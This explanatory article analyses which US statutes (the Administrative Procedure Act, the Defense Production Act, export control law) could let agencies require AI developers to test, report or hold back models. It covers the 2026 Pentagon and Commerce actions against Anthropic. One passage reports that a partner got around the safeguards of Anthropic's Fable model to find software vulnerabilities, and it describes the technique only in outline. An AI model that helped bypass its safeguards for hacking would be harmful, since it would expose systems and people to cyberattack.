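# Federal statutory authority to impose safety duties on AI developers in the United States

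## How a federal agency gets the power to bind a company

Statutory authority is the power to bind private parties, granted by an act of Congress to a federal agency or the President. Nearly every federal obligation on a business rests on such a grant. Whether anyone in the federal government can order an AI company to test a new model, report a danger or delay a release therefore depends on what Congress has enacted, and as of December 2026 it has enacted no law written for that purpose. Officials who want to act have turned to older laws on defense production, exports, emergencies and consumer protection, but lawyers disagree about how much those laws allow.

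The safety duties in dispute are legally enforceable obligations to report, test, reduce a risk, obtain permission or stop. They fall on developers, the companies that train AI models. Deployers build a model into a product or use it, as a bank does when it scores loan applications with purchased software. Many federal regulators already supervise deployers such as banks, landlords, employers and schools, but a company that only trains models may have no regulator of its own. Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, which bills in Congress often define as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

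### From the Constitution to a penalty

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make law. Congress can pass a statute that lets an agency do part of this work, most often because the agency has the technical expertise to settle details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. The agency can then issue a rule or an order under that statute. It can seek a penalty against a company that disobeys, provided that Congress has authorized the penalty too. The company can ask a court to throw out the rule or order on the ground that the agency went beyond the power the statute gave it.

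Congress wrote this chain into a general law, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under section 558(b), reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency may impose a sanction or issue a binding rule or order only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law." The U.S. Code's *§ 551. Definitions* (2020) defines sanctions to include fines, seizures and any "requirement, limitation, or other condition affecting the freedom of a person", and it counts a corporation as a person, so even a mild safety duty needs a statute behind it. Section 555(c) of the same title of the U.S. Code also bars an agency from demanding a report or carrying out an inspection "except as authorized by law."

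An executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*), and few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off the effects of a strike. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

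Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case gave later courts their test. A President's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. When Congress has been silent, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where whether the action is lawful tends to depend on events. A presidential order telling AI developers to hold back a model, without a statute authorizing it, would fall in this zone at best.

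Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, told the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful models to report on their training, security measures and safety test results. The order could instruct Commerce, but the power to compel the companies had to come from another source. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) traces that power to the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct and survey industry for the national defense. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, as a later President generally can.

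An order with no such statute behind it binds only the government. In September 2026 Trump directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "Artificial Intelligence". The order covered only official communications and other non-statutory documents, so Musk was free to ignore it. He agreed to rename his AI business to match, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

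### The instruments

An agency with statutory authority must still choose how to use it. The most formal way is to issue a rule after notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites the legal authority for it. It takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days, then publishes a final rule with its reasons and its answers to the comments. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later and then binds the companies it covers as a statute would. An agency may skip the procedure for military or foreign affairs functions, or where following it would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest, and these exceptions could matter for AI.

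An order to one company can take effect much faster than a rule made through public rulemaking. On August 26, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sent the chipmaker Nvidia a letter requiring a license for exports of certain chips to China and Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, without public rulemaking.

In an enforcement suit, an agency accuses a company of having broken a statute, and the judgment or settlement defines the company's duty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, built up data-security duties this way, arguing that the statutory ban on "unfair" practices required companies to protect customers' data with reasonable measures. Most of the companies settled, agreeing to specified practices and outside audits, and a few had to delete models they had developed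 with illegally collected data. These terms bind only the company that signs them, though its competitors presumably take them into account.

A subpoena compels documents or testimony. A U.S. Department of Justice survey of agencies' subpoena powers found that Congress grants this power and statutes set its limits. If a company refuses to comply, the agency must ask a court to enforce the subpoena. A judge who finds the demand lawful will order the company to comply or face contempt. Some agencies can also demand written reports. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an FTC order for special reports from salt producers, reasoning that an agency with investigative duties under a statute may seek information about a probable violation before it charges anyone.

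Contract terms bind a company because it signed them. The President can set purchasing policy under the Procurement Act, and courts have generally required only that the policy have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient buying. The Institute for Law & AI thinks AI safety clauses in federal contracts would likely survive that test. But a developer can escape the clauses by giving up federal contracts. Guidance is weaker still because it binds no company by itself. It explains how an agency reads the law or plans to apply it, and the agency can issue it without notice and comment.

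### Five kinds of duty and one example

Safety duties differ in how much they require of a company. A reporting duty requires it to hand over information, often information it already has. A testing duty requires it to produce information at its own expense. A duty to reduce a risk affects how the developer designs or guards the model. A licensing requirement bars the developer from acting until an agency approves, and a duty to stop ends the activity. These duties are listed only roughly from least to most demanding, since an order to stop one model may burden the industry less than a license requirement for every model. Licensing also places duties on the agency. Under section 558(c), it must decide within a reasonable time, and before it withdraws a license it must normally give written notice and a chance to comply, except where the violation was willful or public health, interest or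 safety requires otherwise.

To compare the statutes, suppose a developer has finished training a new model, and the government wants it to test whether the model can help someone develop biological weapons, report the result to an agency, and hold the release if the model fails.

Each of the three parts raises a different legal issue. To require the report, the government needs a power to collect information. To require the test, it needs more, because a power to collect existing records may not include a power to make a company run an experiment. The legal form of the hold depends on how the rule is written. The hold is a duty to stop after a bad result if the rule sets the failing mark and the developer applies it, but it is a licensing requirement if an agency has to review the result and clear the model first.

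Any statute that officials offer as a basis for this duty has to survive three questions:

- Does it cover this subject, the danger that a general-purpose model helps someone make a biological weapon?
- Does it allow this kind of command, whether a test, a report or a hold?
- Does it cover this company, which may hold no federal contract and may sell only to Americans?

A statute may authorize one part of the duty but not another. For instance, a power to survey industry might let an agency require the report but not the hold. Judges decide what an unclear statute means, and since 2024 they have no longer deferred to the agency's reading.

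The main candidates, most of them from the Institute for Law & AI's survey, are these:

| Agency | Statute | What the agency could try to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, in the Commerce Department | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Demand information from developers |
| BIS | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through the Export Administration Regulations | Require licenses for exports, including some transfers of software and technology |
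| Commerce Department, acting for the President | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Investigate, regulate or block transactions with a foreign element in a declared emergency |
| FTC | Federal Trade Commission Act | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices; compel answers for industry studies |
| Agencies that buy AI | Procurement Act | Write safety conditions into contracts |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | None of its own | Test models by agreement |

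The institute also looked at laws on nuclear energy, dangerous pathogens and foreign investment, and rated them less promising.

### The center that tests but cannot command

The office that comes closest to carrying out the sample duty today has no power to impose it. The Biden administration created it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. In 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Since the "Super Intelligence" order, it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page for the center lists its tasks, which include voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers,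 and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack, biological threats and chemical weapons.

In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind to test models before release, alongside renegotiated versions of its 2024 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. The testing and reporting parts of the sample duty can therefore be done by consent. But a developer that declined to take part, or released a model that had performed badly in testing, would break no rule that the center could enforce.

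The reason is that the executive branch set up the center, which "lacks a formal authorization from Congress", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. This mattered in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the center as only peripherally involved, although it sits in the same department, had apparently tested the model days earlier, and employs some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. Commerce could invoke an export statute, though it is unclear whether a court would have upheld that use. The center could only offer expertise, which no official or company was legally obliged to heed.

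Putting the center into law would not necessarily change this. In late June, a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would authorize $20 million a year and a process for voluntary agreements, but would deny the center's director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority." It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using what a developer shares with the center to regulate the developer's related activity, so a bad result in a voluntary test would be hard to turn into a binding order. The Senate's version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, also places the center under a title on "voluntary" standards.

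Some lawyers and policy analysts think voluntary testing is enough. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that the administration lacks the authority to make developers submit models for vetting and does not need it. They reason that the public would blame a laboratory that skipped federal testing if criminals then used its model for cyberattacks, and that developers would find a testing window of two or three weeks easier to accept than a mandatory regime. This argument is persuasive for the leading companies, which have reputations to protect and already cooperate, but much less so for a developer that cares little about its reputation or about cooperating.

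### How far existing law goes

Two opposing views of the older statutes appeared in print in 2024. One is in *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, by Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues, a joint project of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the regulatory policy group Governing for Impact. The paper argues that, with no legislation in sight, agencies "must be ready to deploy every tool at their disposal", and it offers more than 80 recommendations for the White House and for labor, education, housing and financial regulators. There was some reason to think that agencies had not looked hard at their own powers. When the White House budget office told them in 2020 to list their statutory authorities over AI, apparently only the Department of Health and Human Services answered in detail. The paper does not assess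 how its recommendations would fare in court, though it says this must be done before anyone acts on them, and it still calls for new legislation.

The Institute for Law & AI considered whether the government could use existing law to track and license the hardware for frontier models, the creation of the models and their dissemination. Its "short answer" is "no". In its view, a comprehensive licensing program for a transformative technology should not normally come from the executive without Congress. It also surveys statutes that might each authorize part of such a program, including some that would probably face serious legal challenges.

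The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different companies and different duties. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues deal mostly with the use of AI, where a regulator often already supervises the deployer. The institute is discussing a license for developers. The sample duty binds developers but requires less than a full licensing regime, so neither position settles whether an agency could impose it. The duty has to be checked against the statutes one at a time. Its reporting requirement is the natural place to start, because a President has already cited a statute as authority for one.

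## Compelled reporting under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to turn civilian industry toward military needs. Four of its seven titles have lapsed, leaving Titles I, III and VII. Title I lets the President put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets him pay companies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including section 705, which covers the collection of information. President Biden's 2023 reporting order apparently rested on section 705.

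### What counts as national defense

The President may use the act's main powers only for "the national defense". The current definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity." Congress has repeatedly expanded it, adding emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003. In testimony to the House, Levin (2025) noted that a broader definition also broadens the purposes for which a President may use the act.

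*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes this trend and describes the act as "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention", though its main complaint is about subsidies. The act's breadth makes the sample duty easier to justify. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon threatens homeland security on any ordinary reading of that term. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the interagency committee that coordinates the Title I powers also counts terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics among the events those powers can address.

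### The power to ask

Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person, as he finds necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act. The government must keep most of what it collects confidential. Anyone who refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a small sum for a frontier developer, although few large companies would want to defend a prosecution. Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which exercises it through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

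BIS has mostly used this authority for industrial base assessments, which are one-time studies. It picks a sector that matters to defense, sends the companies in it a mandatory questionnaire, and writes up the answers. It finished an assessment of the communications technology industry's supply chains in February 2022, and it last surveyed the artificial intelligence sector in 1994. In November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what is holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America.

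Biden's October 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to collect information "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing, or intending to develop, what it called dual-use foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by making it easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. Companies had to report who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include the results of any such testing related to biological weapons.

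That comes close to the reporting part of the sample duty. But the interim language covered tests "the company has conducted", so it did not clearly require developers to run any. A developer that ran no tests would have had no results to report, so the rule gave developers worried about bad results a small reason to test less.

The order never named section 705. The Institute for Law & AI inferred that section 705 was the legal basis from the order's wording and later Commerce statements. By January 29, 2024, Commerce had announced on social media that it had begun to require reports, but it had published no rule or details.

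### The 2024 proposal

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the collection regular. A company would have to report if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to conduct one within six months. It would also have to report if it acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS expected no more than about 15 companies to meet either threshold.

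Reports would have been due every quarter. After each one, BIS could have asked about training, security, ownership of the weights, red-team results, and anything else bearing on a model's safety or national security, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The thresholds measured computing power, which a company can calculate before it knows what its model can do. The rule would therefore have reached the largest developers early but missed smaller models with the same dangerous capabilities.

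BIS had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule since. Section 705 did not change, so a later President could issue a new order, or BIS could propose a new rule under its delegated power.

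### The argument for mandatory reports

The legal case for a rule of this kind runs roughly as follows:

1. National defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and frontier models bear on both.
2. Section 705 reaches "any person", so a developer needs no federal contract to fall under it.
3. The President may demand whatever information he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the act.
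4. The government cannot judge whether industry can supply safe and reliable models for defense, or how exposed the country is to dangerous ones, without knowing what developers' own tests show.
5. The President has delegated the power to Commerce, so BIS can collect the reports.

The fourth step is the most open to challenge, because the information has to serve the administration of the Defense Production Act specifically. The act provides for priority contracts, allocation, subsidies, industry studies and voluntary agreements, but it contains no general power to keep dangerous products off the market. In 2024, BIS tried to address this by tying its questions to the defense industry, which was starting to build on these models and needed them to be dependable. That justifies questions about reliability and stolen weights quite well, but it is a weaker justification for demanding biological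 weapons test results, unless homeland security is a sufficient purpose by itself.

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups attacked the 2023 order on other grounds. One objection was that the act is "about production… not restriction". The Institute for Law & AI considers this objection legally dubious. It looks weak against a reporting rule, because a company that has filed its report may still build and release any model. The objection has more force against a rule that holds back a model's release.

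Critics also objected that AI presented no national emergency. The institute is equally doubtful about this objection. Neither the definition of national defense nor the quoted text of section 705 requires a declared emergency. H.R. 7688, a House bill to renew the act, would add such a condition to Title I, which would make little sense if the act already contained it. According to the Congressional Research Service's description, the bill would not add the condition to the information power.

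The length of the reporting duty is a harder problem, because past surveys were one-time and the order called for reports with no end date. The institute considers this unusual and potentially troubling as executive overreach. It notes that when Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect such data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners. His remark is not binding on courts, and the statute allows collection "by regulation", which normally creates continuing duties. A company could still fairly argue that decades of one-time surveys show how Congress and the agencies understood the power. That argument would be stronger if a court treated the rule as a major question needing clear authorization from Congress.

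No court ruled on the order's reporting requirements. Nobody had sued when the institute published its analysis in 2024, and the order was revoked the following January. Based on the statute's text alone, the government's power to require companies to report existing test results looks fairly strong, but its power to make them run new tests is much less certain.

### Could Title I force a company to supply a model?

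Title I lets the government compel companies to act as well as report information, through a priorities power and an allocations power. Under the priorities power, agencies attach a rating to a contract, and the supplier must fill rated orders before unrated ones. Defense buyers routinely use these ratings, including for software. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used them to obtain masks and ventilators on the government's schedule. The allocations power lets the President ration resources among users "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he finds necessary or appropriate. The statute also lets him require companies to accept contracts they are capable of performing.

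In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to invoke the act and use the software without the company's agreement.

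Whether the act authorizes a demand depends on what the government asks for, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The government could clearly require a company to fill its order first for a product the company already sells to others. Its legal case is weaker if it demands something the company does not sell. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, its regulation lets a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied", or from a buyer who will not meet the company's regular terms of sale. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, reports that some agencies believe they can compel companies to make products they do not ordinarily supply. He thinks Congress would have needed to write that power clearly into the law, and that it did not.

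So the dispute over Claude depended on what counted as the product. The government could argue that Claude without the contract's restrictions is the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly toward the government because the allocation power covers conditions so broadly.

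An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and forcing a company to train one would raise free speech questions that no court has settled. The government's one textual argument would be that the act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge refused the request, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to grant. But the Apple cases involved a general procedural statute, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion, so the government would have a stronger case.

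The question never reached a judge. By that Friday, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to a supply chain risk designation against the company. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had protested, and that Warren said Congress had not passed the act to let officials "extort American companies". Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court for the threat to work. Companies facing criminal penalties would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency order, and some would give in without going to court.

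Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on a model, the opposite of a safety duty. But the reading of the law that favored him could be used for either purpose. If the President may set conditions on how a developer supplies a model, a different President could try to make safety testing one of them.

### Could it stop a release?

The Institute for Law & AI describes two indirect ways to use Title I to restrain AI development. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met its safety requirements, or order developers that did not meet them to prioritize other work. The institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and thinks it unlikely. It notes that the pandemic orders served to increase production of particular goods.

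The institute reports no use of the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, but Rozenshtein counts pandemic measures that redirected medical supplies to domestic use as uses of it. One of these is a closer precedent for a hold, though it involved masks and gloves. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Title I to bar exports of certain types unless it approved them.

That reasoning does not fit a dangerous model well. Before using Title I to control general distribution in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to that market. Masks easily met these conditions in 2020. A finished model is not scarce, because its developer can copy it at almost no cost, and officials would be restricting it to prevent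 misuse, not to relieve a shortage. Chips and data centers are scarce, so allocating them would fit the statute better, but it would be a roundabout way to restrict a model that failed a safety test.

### Voluntary agreements and antitrust

Developers that want to coordinate on safety may break antitrust law if they agree with rivals to delay their products. Section 708 of the act lets the President invite companies to make voluntary agreements and plans of action that help provide for the national defense. A company that acts under an approved agreement can raise it as a defense in a civil or criminal antitrust case. Before approval, the Attorney General must find that the companies could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition.

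The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI companies could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or even pause or pace the growth of their training runs. The agreement could include all three parts of the sample duty, but it would impose no duty on developers that did not join.

In June 2026, Trump invoked section 708 so that arms manufacturers could work together on production bottlenecks, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* put the preparation at nine months, which is a long time given the pace of AI model releases. The same month, Representative Bob Latta proposed a separate route for AI in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would exempt companies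 from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks in good faith or coordinate on delays to reduce them. His proposal suggests that section 708 does not give developers all the legal assurance they want.

### Is the act in force?

The Defense Production Act is in force, but its current term ends on December 11, 2026. Congress has always given the act an expiry date, and has reauthorized its provisions at least 53 times since 1950. The last long renewal ended on September 30, 2025, and the act lapsed until November, when Congress revived it through January 30, 2026. A defense bill then extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The stopgap funding law that Trump signed in September extended it to December 11. The text of that extension changes the expiry date and contains nothing about AI (Senate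 Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

Representative Joe Courtney said on December 5 that negotiators will probably extend the stopgap into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. The Defense Production Act may well be extended with it, as it was in September, but that is not certain. If the Act lapsed, section 705 and the main Title I powers would expire. Section 708 would survive because Congress exempted it from the expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes.

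H.R. 7688 would renew the act to 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. The bill's main AI provision would create a subcommittee to study emerging technologies, including AI, and advise the government, but the subcommittee would not regulate anyone. After the Anthropic dispute, Representative Sam Liccardo planned an amendment to stop agencies from retaliating against AI vendors, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026).

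The bill's general changes would matter more for a safety duty. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information to $100,000 and bar the President from using the information-gathering power to collect sensitive personal data. A reporting rule for developers would remain about as feasible as it is now. A hold under Title I would become harder because the President would need a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The committee draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also limit any control over civilian distribution to one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days.

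## Export controls and whether access to a model is an export

The Defense Production Act gives the government fairly good authority to demand a developer's test results but weak authority to hold back a model. The reverse is true of export law, because it works mainly by requiring licenses to send items abroad. Congress gave this system a permanent basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In June 2026 Commerce used these powers against two Anthropic models, only one of which was open to the public, and Anthropic switched both off for every user. No court has decided whether Commerce had the authority to do this.

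### What the terms mean

The EAR applies to commodities, software and technology, which it calls items. A chip is a commodity. Its design files are technology, which the statute defines as information "in tangible or intangible form" that is necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The regulations use "required" where the statute uses "necessary", as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out, and the difference could matter in a close case.

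An export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the country. The regulations also cover deemed exports, in which someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the United States. If a Brazilian engineer studies controlled chip designs in a California office, for example, that counts as an export to Brazil. The rule's reach therefore depends on what counts as a release, which BIS has traditionally limited to cases where the technology itself changes hands or becomes visible.

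Information that is "published" falls outside the EAR. The test is whether the public can get it without restrictions on passing it further.

BIS controls exports through a list of items and through rules on end use and end user. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and describes an item by its technical traits. Whether an exporter needs a license for a listed item usually depends on the destination. The end-use and end-user rules apply whether or not an item is on the list. *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that for more than 30 years the EAR has prohibited the export of any American item by someone who knows it would support a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

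In 2022, BIS imposed an immediate license requirement on Nvidia through an "is informed" letter. BIS does not publish these letters, and according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), they often come before broader public restrictions.

### The attempt to list model weights

BIS has put models on the control list only once. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), a developer would have needed a license to send such weights to any country, with a presumption of denial for countries outside a listed group. A companion provision extended the control to weights trained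 abroad on chips and servers subject to American rules.

BIS exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model, so the control would have narrowed each time someone published a larger one. Presumably BIS reasoned that requiring a license does little good when foreigners can download a stronger model. BIS believed that no existing model met the entry's terms.

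The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, because the rule "would have stifled American innovation". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) dates the formal repeal to a rule that BIS released in November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this rule removed ECCN 4E091. The entry was therefore apparently still in the regulations, unenforced, when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026, but Commerce relied on other provisions.

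### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. Anthropic had shared Mythos, which had strong hacking abilities, only with selected organizations. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to get a license for any export, reexport (from one foreign country to another) or in-country transfer (within one foreign country) of either model. The requirement covered every destination and every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

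Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

The letter did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, so it switched both off for everyone and kept its other models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it was complying but disagreed that a narrow flaw should force the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

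The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

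Lutnick's letter gave another reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The report rested on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. The difference between the reasons matters legally, because a safeguard that can be bypassed does not by itself show that a foreign intelligence service is likely to use the model.

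Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing center in the same department. But according to press accounts, the center was only peripherally involved.

### How the controls ended

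Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained subject to export controls. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote, without elaborating, that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models.

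On June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he wrote that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks the models now presented and that a license was "no longer required". Anthropic began to restore access. In the meantime it had changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer suggests this was presumably to comply with the controls. The change may matter in any future dispute, because a developer that can identify foreign users could obey a similar letter and keep serving Americans.

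### The provisions Commerce cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, and neither fits the letter well. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS inform a company that it needs a license where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use" or end user. The section covers particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding a risk. But a license requirement for every foreign person, including Canadians and Japanese, has no precedent under this provision. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter also failed to explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

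The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, is part of ECRA. It authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. It is broad enough to cover a frontier model, but it has procedural requirements. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that, as they read the statute, section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. They also asked about the evidence for the decision and the conditions for lifting the controls.

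Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because "is informed" letters do not go through the process used for license applications. This is a reasonably good defense of using section 744.22, but it does not obviously answer the representatives' point, which concerned the separate procedure for emerging technologies. Commerce seems to have wanted the speed of section 744.22 and the breadth of the emerging-technologies procedure, and a court might have required it to choose between them.

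Both grounds also presuppose that Anthropic was exporting something.

### What Anthropic could have been exporting

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written three days after the letter and before its text became public, called the legal framework "facially plausible". He contrasted it with the Pentagon's attempt to brand Anthropic a supply chain risk, which he considered legally dubious. In his view, whether the controls applied depended on how far they purported to reach. There were three possibilities:

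- The export is the weights, so the control covers anyone who receives or handles them.
- The export is the model's output, where an answer contains information that the EAR controls.
- The export is any use of the running model by a foreign person.

The government's legal case is weaker for broader export controls, and the June letter, as both Commerce and Anthropic applied it, depended on the broadest reading of the law.

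#### The weights

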